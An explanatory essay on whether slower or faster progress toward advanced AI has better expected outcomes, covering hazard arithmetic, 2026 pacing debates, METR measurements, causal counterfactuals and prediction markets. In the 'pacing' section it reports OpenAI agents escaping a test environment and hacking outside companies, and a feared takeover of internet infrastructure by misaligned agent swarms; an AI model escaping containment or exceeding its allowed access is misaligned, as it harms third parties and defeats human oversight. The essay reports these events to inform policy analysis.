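# Comparing slow and fast transitions to advanced AI by their expected outcomes

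## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence is improving quickly, and people disagree about whether it should improve faster or slower. A faster path to very capable AI would bring medical cures and economic growth sooner, while a slower path would give researchers more time to prevent disasters and governments, companies and workers more time to adapt. Nobody knows whether the technology will go well, so a comparison of the two paths has to average over many possible futures. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have built formal models of this trade-off, and since mid-2026 the heads of the leading AI companies have argued about it in public.

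### Arrival date and takeoff period

*Advanced AI* means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, such as research, programming, planning and paperwork, but not necessarily physical work. The *arrival date* is when such AI first exists. The *takeoff period* is the time from when AI automates its own development to when it far surpasses top human experts.

The arrival date and the length of the takeoff can vary separately. Advanced AI might arrive in 2028, a year into a takeoff that lasts eleven years, or in 2045, in the middle of a takeoff that lasts three months. "A slow transition" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says whether the arrival is later, the takeoff is longer, or both. A later arrival gives people more years with weak systems, while a longer takeoff gives them more time with strong ones, which are more dangerous but also more informative to study.

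The disaster that people hope to avoid is usually human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Either one counts as a *catastrophe*.

### Expected value, hazard and discounting

The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an invented example, a good outcome is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The fast path has a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80. The slow path has a 10 percent chance, but its good outcome is worth 85 because it comes later and some people who would have enjoyed it have died waiting. Its expected value is 0.9 × 85 = 76.5, which is lower than the fast path's even though the fast path is twice as likely to end in catastrophe. If the delayed good outcome is worth 95 instead, the slow path has the higher expected value, at 85.5. The two paths are equal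 when the delayed outcome is worth 80 / 0.9, or about 88.9, so halving the risk is worth it here as long as the delay reduces the value of a good outcome by less than about 11 percent.

Danger that stretches over time needs a rate. A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The event can be a catastrophe, or one person's death from ordinary causes. Adding up the hazard over a whole period gives the *cumulative hazard*, H, and the probability that the event happens at some point in the period is

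1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 2 percent a year for ten years gives H = 0.2 and a probability of 18.1 percent. The answer falls a little short of 20 percent because the danger in year ten only matters if the first nine years went well. To see where the formula comes from, chop the period into n short slices, each with a chance H/n of disaster. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/n)^n, which approaches e^(−H) as the slices get shorter. For small H the correction hardly matters. For large H it matters a lot: H = 1 means a 63 percent chance of disaster, not certainty.

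Hazards are useful because, unlike probabilities, they add up across periods. Suppose the fast path takes two years at a hazard of 10 percent a year, and the slow path takes six years at 4 percent a year. The fast path then has H = 0.2 and a risk of 18.1 percent, while the slow path has H = 0.24 and a risk of 21.3 percent. A slower path can therefore be safer in every year and still be more dangerous overall. In this example, the slow path is safer overall only if its yearly hazard drops below 3.3 percent. The same arithmetic applies to people who are waiting. Someone with a 1 percent yearly chance of dying who needs a cure that is five years away has a 4.9 percent chance of dying first.

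The *discount rate* is the rate at which a benefit counts for less the further off it is. At a rate r, a benefit t years away keeps a fraction e^(−rt) of its value. Economists discount because people are impatient, because people in the future will probably be richer, and because the benefit may never come. Philosophers dispute whether impatience is a good reason when the choice affects other people's lives. The rate matters much more for long delays than for short ones. In the earlier choice between a 20 percent risk on the fast path and a 10 percent risk on the slow one, we can assume that discounting is the only drawback of delay. At 3 percent a year, a two-year delay has an expected value of 84.8, compared with 80 for the fast path, while a ten-year delay has an expected value of only 66.7. At 1 percent, the ten-year delay has an expected value of 81.4, slightly higher than the fast path's.

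### From a philosophical question to a practical one

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that delaying technology loses vast potential value, but that reducing existential risk matters far more. A separate dispute concerned how AI takeoff would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected a sudden jump in capability. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected AI to transform the economy step by step first. People called these views "fast" and "slow" takeoff, but the labels are misleading because gradual progress can still be very quick. In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a model on the gradual side of the dispute. His central estimate was that AI would take only about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, by economic value, to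 being able to do all of them.

That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. The labs did not pause. In October 2025 campaigners called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

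The next letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was published on July 28, 2026, by employees of the leading AI developers. The reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the text when it had 1,224 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In an early tally that Mowshowitz quotes, signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff.

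The signatories wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of pacing development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of acceleration,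 then conceded on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the letter for "softpedaling" a threat to civilization. Analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, objected that "pacing" could cover almost any policy. IFP proposes a version that sets thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and, once a threshold is crossed, shifts computing power and talent towards safety work or wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster under this scheme than they do today, so a "paced" future need not be slow by present standards.

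In September, Amodei moved from wanting the option to slow AI development to wanting to use it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

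Amodei did not support a pause earlier because, in his view, the idea "made little sense" in 2023, when nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks that "even an extra year or two" before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

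This claim is about *safety productivity*, meaning how much a month of safety research reduces later hazard. If he is right, a month of delay in 2026 is worth far more than a month in 2023, and the timing of a slowdown matters as much as its length. The argument is stronger for laboratory research than for politics. The July letter says the world lacks the tools to pace AI, and governments could have started building those tools in 2023 without any misbehaving models to study.

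White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal, though Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### How fast AI is moving now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the length of task that a model can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. To get the human times, the researchers timed people with relevant expertise on the same tasks, which mostly involve software. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model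 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The estimated doubling time is more robust than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while one plausible kind of systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that factor amounts to a bit over four months of progress, which is tolerable for questions about speed.

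A bigger worry is whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to messier work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matched models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead, and some of the tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible. But these caveats are unlikely to account for such a large gap, and a 27-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can do three days of any researcher's job.

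There is more direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders cannot check most of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that METR's researchers looked inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. With some uncertainty, they attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing the research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

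Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He describes a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which raises total research effort and so produces better models. He now thinks the link from better models to more labour is much stronger than he used to. But research also needs experiments, which require computing power, so even a huge supply of AI researchers might be limited by a shortage of chips. Full automation could therefore arrive sooner without the takeoff period shrinking by nearly as much.

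### The case for speed

The best-known description of what advanced AI could bring comes from a 2024 essay by Amodei, which the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes. He predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which AI helps biologists and doctors make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. In the essay that calls for a slowdown, he still expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A delay of a few years would mean more deaths like that of his father, who he mentions died of an illness a few years before doctors could cure it.

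*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that for people now alive even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports independent safety evaluators but told companies they "also need to accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised accelerationist followers to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever".

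Rivalry between countries gives people another reason to hurry. Amodei warns that not building the technology could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. When he proposed pacing, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry accused US organizations of "fearmongering", and White reports that China has no plans to slow down. If only one country slows down, advanced AI may arrive at about the same time but with a different country in the lead.

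How much a slowdown would delay cures and reduce growth depends on what it slows. IFP points out that computing power and talent taken away from automated AI research could go into medical applications and wider use of existing models, which might spread the benefits more broadly. Slowing the development of frontier models would delay cures relatively little if existing models can do much of the medical work, but patients would have to wait for any cures that need models nobody has built yet.

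## Stating exactly which two futures are compared

A slowdown can delay the arrival of advanced AI, lengthen the takeoff, or lengthen the time between companies having a capability and most people using it. Some policies lengthen one of these intervals and shorten another. The table gives invented dates for a *baseline*, the future expected without any new policy, and for three policies, each of which people could reasonably describe as slowing AI down.

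| Future | AI automates its own development | Advanced AI arrives | AI far surpasses top experts | Most people use advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Three-year pause on training large models, while chip production continues | 2031 | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 |
| Limits on automated AI research | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | 2033 |
| Licences for every commercial use | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2038 |

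The pause delays advanced AI by two years, but companies stockpile chips in the meantime (researchers call this an *overhang*), so the takeoff lasts one year instead of two. The limits on automated research delay advanced AI by only one year but stretch the takeoff to six years. The pause is therefore the slower of these two futures by arrival date but the faster by takeoff, and it brings the most dangerous systems two years sooner. Licensing changes nothing inside the companies, which would have AI far beyond any human expert for eight years before most people could use advanced AI. That might protect jobs, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power.

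### Why it is slower, and slower than what

Two futures in which advanced AI arrives on the same date can still carry different risks, depending on what caused the delay. A treaty would leave behind inspectors and perhaps some trust between governments. A war that destroyed chip factories could delay AI by just as long and leave governments unable to cooperate. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, makes a similar point about the First World War. If Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo, Austria-Hungary's response would have depended on whether the assassin had missed, killed only the Archduke's wife, or never tried.

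Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, considers what Virmajoki would have had for breakfast without any oatmeal in the kitchen. The answer depends on why the oatmeal is missing. Virmajoki would have had bread if the children had eaten all the oatmeal, but there would have been no bread either if nobody had gone shopping. Virmajoki doesn't find this very troubling, because someone who wants to know the effect of the oatmeal itself can imagine that it simply vanishes. Changing only the speed of AI development in the same way is the right approach for isolating the effect of speed. But a government can't get the delay without the treaty that produces it, so it needs an estimate of all the treaty's effects, including those unrelated to slowing AI.

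People also choose different baselines without noticing. Suppose that without new policy the doubling time of METR's time horizons would fall from 3.6 months to two next year, and that a regulation keeps it at 3.6. Horizons then grow tenfold over the year instead of 64-fold. This is a drastic slowdown compared with what would have happened without the regulation, but progress is no slower than it is today. The baseline also moves when companies change their plans, so Anthropic's existing training delay is not a benefit of a treaty proposed now.

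### Closest worlds

Nobody can observe the future that doesn't happen, so it isn't obvious what could make a claim about it true. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) gives the best-known answer. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some possible world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. Whether such a claim is true therefore depends on what counts as similar.

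The philosopher Kit Fine had objected with an example about Richard Nixon. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and the signal fizzles out looks much more like ours than a world in ruins does, so Lewis's theory seems to imply that there would have been no war. Lewis replied with a ranking of what matters for similarity:

1. avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature;
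2. matching our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible;
3. avoiding even small violations of the laws;
4. approximate resemblance, which counts for little or nothing.

The closest world is therefore exactly like ours until shortly before the button press. Then a tiny miracle occurs, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain, after which events follow the ordinary laws and the missiles launch. Stopping the signal would take a second miracle, and even then the world would not match ours exactly, because Nixon's fingerprints would still be on the button.

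Comparing two AI futures means keeping the past as it was, changing one thing, and working out the consequences. An analyst who imagines a takeoff ten years longer can't assume that the same companies stay in the lead or the same governments stay in power just because that keeps the two futures similar.

Lewis also describes a tempting mistake that he calls *back-tracking*. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. This reasoning changes the past to make the supposition more natural. So does the argument that if AI companies slowed down, they would have to have become more cautious, and cautious companies build safer systems. Lewis points out that the phrase "would have to have"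 is often a sign of back-tracking. On the ordinary reading, the companies slow down despite being exactly as careless as they are now.

### Interventions

*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl 2013) defines counterfactuals using equations instead of similarity between worlds. Each variable in a causal model has an equation that describes how its causes determine its value. To find out what would happen if X were x, Pearl replaces the equation for X with X = x, leaves every other equation unchanged and solves for the other variables. He writes this replacement as do(X = x).

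Setting a variable is different from learning its value. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." To judge the first sentence, we keep the known fact that Kennedy died and revise our beliefs about who shot him. To judge the second, we imagine that Oswald didn't shoot and work out what would have happened next. "If the takeoff turns out to be slow" and "if we made the takeoff slow" differ in the same way.

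The difference can be large. In an invented example, half of all possible worlds are cautious about AI, half are careless, and caution affects both how fast the transition happens and how dangerous it is.

| Type of world | Share that are slow | Risk of catastrophe if slow | Risk if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 5% | 8% |
| Careless | 20% | 25% | 28% |

Since the two types are equally common, 80 percent of slow worlds are cautious and 80 percent of fast worlds are careless. The average risks are

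slow worlds: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%

fast worlds: 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 28% = 24%

Slow worlds are 15 percentage points safer. But the table shows that slowing any particular world down reduces its risk by only 3 points. To get the causal effect, Pearl's *adjustment formula* weights each type of world by how common it is overall, instead of how common it is among slow or fast worlds:

P(catastrophe | do(slow)) = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%

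P(catastrophe | do(fast)) = 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 28% = 18%

The other 12 points come from caution. Cautious worlds are 20 points safer than careless ones at either speed. The share of worlds that are cautious is 60 points higher among slow worlds than among fast ones, which gives 0.6 × 20 = 12.

Comparing average risk in slow and fast worlds can even get the direction of the effect wrong. If we swap the two risk columns, slowness adds 3 points of risk in every world. Yet slow worlds still look much safer, because they average 12 percent risk and fast worlds average 21 percent.

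If we learn that we live in a fast world, we can use Pearl's three-step procedure to calculate how risky it would have been if someone had slowed it down. First, we use the evidence to update our beliefs about the background conditions, which makes our world 80 percent likely to be careless. Second, we set the speed to slow. Third, we calculate the resulting risk, which is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%. Slowing down would have reduced the risk from 24 to 21 percent. That is still higher than the 9 percent risk in a typical slow world, because our world would probably still have been careless.

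The adjustment only works if the analyst adjusts for the right variables. Caution should be adjusted for because it existed beforehand and influenced both speed and risk. Safety research that people do in the extra time, however, is one of the ways slowness reduces risk. If the whole 3-point benefit came from such research, an analyst who held the amount of research constant would conclude that speed makes no difference. Pearl distinguishes the *direct effect*, which leaves out such intermediate steps, from the effect that runs through them. A person deciding whether to slow AI down usually needs to know the two effects combined.

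A harder problem is that only one transition to advanced AI will ever happen, so nobody can compare outcomes across many slow and fast transitions the way epidemiologists compare smokers with non-smokers. The estimates have to come from models, judgment and partial analogies, and Pearl's method can only ensure that people combine them correctly.

### Changing as little as possible

Historians and political scientists have long faced the same problem. In 1996, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published six criteria for judging claims about what might have been, and Virmajoki discusses each of them. A good claim names its variables clearly, rests on principles that are consistent with each other, agrees with established theory and statistics, and has testable implications. It should also change as few well-established historical facts as possible, which Tetlock and Belkin call the *minimal-rewrite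 rule*.

Franz Ferdinand's survival satisfies this rule well because the plot against him could easily have failed. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 breaks it. Levy argues that anything that could have produced one would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy. A six-month delay in training a model is a modest change to the world of 2026 by this standard, but a forty-year path to advanced AI would need different chips, investors and governments, which might cause most of the difference in outcome. Virmajoki replies that far-fetched suppositions can still reveal real causes. That seems right, but evidence about such suppositions is much harder to find.

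Levy also warns against too much detail. If a story about a safer slow future needs five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, the whole story has a 33 percent chance of coming true. He asks whether other people's reactions would undo the imagined change. For example, if one company slows down, its rivals might speed up.

The economic historian Robert Fogel made the most famous calculation of this sort. Many historians had treated railroads as indispensable to American growth. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) and a book two years later, Fogel asked how the country would have managed without them. Farmers would usually still have shipped their wheat, using wagons, rivers and canals. National Review recounts that Fogel found 76 percent of farmland lay within forty miles of a navigable waterway, about as far as wagons could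 haul crops economically. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux*, he concluded that railroads added at most 5 percent to national product in 1890.

The same reasoning applies to the benefits of faster AI. If AI finds a cure in 2031 that human researchers with today's models would have found in 2036, the faster path gets credit only for the lives the cure saves in those five years, which could still be millions.

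Later work has cast doubt on Fogel's answer, though his question remains useful. A research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute reports a newer estimate that national product in 1890 would have been 25 percent lower without the railroads, compared with earlier estimates of 2.7 or 3.2 percent. Much of the gain in the newer estimate comes from growth in the US population, so an analyst who held the population fixed would find a smaller effect. Each estimate supposes that the railroads did not exist, but the results differ by a factor of about eight, depending on what else the analyst allows to change.

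The philosopher Jon Elster raised another problem. Fogel had suggested that without railroads, Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Elster asked why, if need produces inventions, it wouldn't also have produced railroads. Virmajoki thinks this objection fails because we can remove the railroads by intervention, without explaining their absence or changing our theories of innovation. But Elster's question does show that removing something once may not be enough. If there is constant pressure to invent railroads, somebody has to keep preventing it. A slowdown in AI similarly needs either a single intervention or continuous enforcement, and anyone comparing it with a faster transition should say which one they assume.

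### The same error in prediction markets

One proposed way to estimate a decision's effects is to have people bet on them. In a *conditional prediction market*, traders bet on an outcome, and they get their money back unless a stated condition comes true. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed *futarchy*, in which a government or company runs one such market for each option and picks the option with the best forecast.

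The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that these markets measure what goes along with a decision, not what it causes. Suppose Tesla's board is thinking of firing Elon Musk, and his replacement would be slightly better. Rumour also has it that the board's chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may damage the company next. Traders will therefore predict a lower share price if Musk goes, even though firing him would help. Anders_H made the general objection in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In the example of cautious and careless worlds, perfectly informed traders would put the risk of catastrophe at 9 percent given a slow transition and 24 percent given a fast one. Experts who answer conditional survey questions can make the same mistake.

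Putting the market in charge doesn't automatically solve the problem. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Based on what is known now, A is the better choice. But if traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a bet on B is worth nearly a dollar, because they win if B always lands heads and get a refund if it doesn't. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders bid B far above A.

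In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are misleading, but he attributes this to new information coming out after traders set a price and before someone decides. He proposes letting insiders trade, announcing the moment of decision just beforehand, and treating "wait" as one of the options if the timing is uncertain. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that the error is rare across the cases he plots, and that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect.

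*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias survives when the market decides. Its example is a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that markets approve such extravagant projects only when the economy is strong, they will forecast high welfare given approval, and the proposal will pass. Hanson's condition would rule this out if the final prices already reflected everything traders know about the economy. But nobody finds out whether the forecast for the rejected option was right, so a false belief about it can last.

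Formal work on decision markets supports the critics on at least one point. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarizes a result by Othman and Sandholm, who showed that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can sometimes profit by causing the organizers to choose a worse option. Suppose option A has a 60 percent chance of success and trades at 59, while option B has a 55 percent chance and trades at 30. Correcting A's price earns almost nothing. A trader who moves last can instead push A down to 50 and B up to 55. The organizers then choose B, the trader profits from having corrected B's price, and the misleading bets on A are refunded.

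*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that no scoring system always rewards honest forecasts if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, but that some can if the choice is partly random. The decision-maker must then sometimes choose an option with a worse forecast, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the proposals that would otherwise pass. *Futarchy is parasitic* calculates that this small amount of randomness has little effect. If a proposal passes 90 percent of the time in a strong economy, deciding 5 percent of cases by coin flip only lowers that to 88 percent.

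Organizers could instead count only the bets on randomly decided cases. Prices would then reflect causal effects in principle, but a rich contractor could keep its own price high at little risk. If 1 percent of cases were random and officials followed the higher price in 80 percent of the others, the contractor would win about 79 percent of the time and have its bets settled only 0.5 percent of the time. It could afford to stake about 158 times the value of the contract.

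Any forecast of how the transition's speed affects outcomes needs an argument about what else would differ between the slow worlds and the fast ones, because nobody can randomize the speed of the whole transition. A regulator could randomize a smaller change, such as giving some AI models an extra month of testing, and learn from the results.

### Questions to ask when someone says slower is safer

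- Which interval gets longer, and does that make another one shorter?
- What causes the delay, and would that cause raise or lower the risk even if the dates stayed the same?
- Is the future slower than today's pace, or slower than the pace to expect without the policy?
- Does "safer" mean a lower risk each year, or a lower risk over the whole transition?
- Does the evidence compare worlds that happen to be slow with worlds that happen to be fast? If so, what else differs between them?
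- What does the estimate hold constant, and would the extra time itself change any of it?
- How much of the world before the slowdown would have to be different for it to happen?
- Who has to keep enforcing the delay, and what will their rivals do?
- What would people use in the meantime instead of the more advanced AI?
- What could we observe in the next year or two that would count against the claim?

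## Deciding what makes one future better

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to slow it down. In a hypothetical example, launching advanced AI today carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and waiting ten years would cut the risk to 15 percent. If the launch goes well, AI cures ageing and disease for everyone still alive. Until the launch, people die at a rate of 1 percent a year, so 9.5 percent of those alive today would die during the wait.

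People now alive have an 80 percent chance of getting the cures if the launch happens today, and an average chance of 0.905 × 0.85, or 77 percent, if it is delayed, so they do better with a launch today. But the delay raises the chance that humanity has a long future from 80 to 85 percent, so anyone who mainly cares about the people who could live in that future will want to wait.

Philosophers call a standard *person-affecting* if it counts only the interests of people who already exist, and *impersonal* if it also counts people who may or may not come to exist. Some person-affecting views include future people who will exist whatever anyone decides, but this makes little difference in practice. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that any choice with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilize which eggs. A child born in 2060 after a slow transition would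 not have existed after a fast one, so the slow transition cannot have made that child better or worse off.

### One percentage point against ten million years

Bostrom's argument for putting safety ahead of speed starts from the impersonal view:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once.
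2. Settling it a century late would therefore lose about 10^23 potential lives, or more than ten trillion for every second of delay. If computers powered by the stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.
3. These lives would probably be worth living, and a good life counts for the same whenever it happens and however many other people exist. Every second of delay is therefore an enormous loss.
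4. Extinction, however, would lose everything. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades, which is a tiny fraction of the total.
5. Even a small cut in *existential risk*, the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, is therefore worth a very long delay. Bostrom values one percentage point at over 10 million years.

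The last figure comes from comparing fractions. Suppose that the future lasts T years, and that waiting d years raises the chance of survival from P to P + 0.01. The wait breaks even when

(P + 0.01) × (T − d) = P × T

so d = 0.01 × T / (P + 0.01). If T is a billion years, d is at least 10 million years.

The number of stars cancels out because it multiplies both sides. Only the length of the future matters, so the same calculation works for readers who doubt that we will settle space and want to count only life on Earth. If civilization lasts a thousand years, reducing the risk by one percentage point still justifies at least ten years of delay. In the opening example, where waiting ten years reduces the risk by five points, the impersonal view favours waiting as long as the future lasts more than 170 years. This partly answers the complaint that the impersonal view lets trillions of imaginary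 people outweigh patients who are dying now. The patients still lose out, but the interests of the next few generations are enough to outweigh theirs, without counting hypothetical people in other galaxies.

Discounting is a more serious problem for the argument. Bostrom thinks it could still hold with some discounting, but at a constant rate of even 1 percent a year, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent is worth only about 15 months of delay, however long the future lasts. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, rejects discounting for impatience alone. He cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when a benefit reached others, such as their children or future generations, and he thinks people's interests should count equally whenever they live. The chance that humanity won't be around to enjoy a later benefit is a better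 reason to discount, but he prefers to model that chance directly because people's choices can change it.

### When progress also brings the end closer

Bostrom counts delay as a loss because the stars burn out on the same schedule whatever humanity does. Ord asks what happens if humanity's end depends on its own progress. He draws a curve of the value humanity produces each year. The area under it is the total value of the future. He then shifts the curve so that everything from now on happens a short time, dt, sooner.

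If the end date is fixed, humanity skips a stretch at today's level of value and gains an equally long stretch at the final level:

change in value ≈ (v_end − v_now) × dt

If the end also comes dt sooner, humanity skips the stretch at today's level and gets nothing in return:

change in value ≈ −v_now × dt

An asteroid or the death of the sun would fit the first formula. An invention that inevitably kills everyone soon after its discovery would fit the second, because faster progress also brings the invention forward. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song. Economists often miss this problem because their models assume progress continues forever, so there is always more future to bring forward.

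Suppose that a year is worth 1 today and will be worth 10 at the end. Bringing everything forward by a year gains 9 if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if it isn't. A one-year delay has the opposite effects. Bringing everything forward therefore gains value on average if the end date has more than a 10 percent chance of being fixed. In general, the threshold is v_now / v_end, so people who expect a far better future need only a small chance of a fixed end date to favour speed.

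But these gains and losses are small compared with changes in risk. Ord calculates that if humanity could last a million years, mostly at a high and steady level of value, moving progress forward by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of surviving near-term dangers by one in a million. If the extra speed raised the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, the harm would be about ten times the benefit. Speed could also reduce risk. Ord notes that if moving forward lets humanity skip a year of danger, the change could be worthwhile even when all later dangers arrive sooner.

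Advanced AI could make all later progress faster, as well as bringing progress forward once. If the future has a fixed end date, a permanent speed-up can be worth far more than a one-time advance, because its value grows with the length of the future. But Ord warns that a speed-up that would have happened anyway shouldn't count as permanent. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who started it early probably just brought it forward. The same is true of advanced AI if it would arrive under both a slow and a fast transition.

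The formulas also assume that everything advances together, including science, law, institutions and moral understanding, whereas faster AI development would push AI ahead of the rest. Forethought calls advancing some kinds of progress relative to others *differential progress*. It points out that if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some things would be good, then advancing the remaining things is probably even worse than advancing everything. Advocates of faster AI therefore have to argue that AI in particular should come sooner, and can't rely on progress having been good on average.

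### People now alive and the value of extra years

Bostrom's 2003 paper reaches a different conclusion for the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would cost each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003 about 40 years of life. This would be a huge disaster, but comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it wouldn't automatically take priority. If some people alive today might live that long, they have far more to lose from extinction, but also from dying of old age before the technology arrives. They have to weigh these two dangers against each other, while someone who wants the largest total of good lives should always choose safety.

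Bostrom's 2026 paper analyzes this trade-off for superintelligence, using the person-affecting view throughout. He says in a preface that he left out the impersonal analysis and that anyone looking for the best timeline overall would have to include it. The paper and the 2003 argument for minimizing risk answer different questions, so both can be right.

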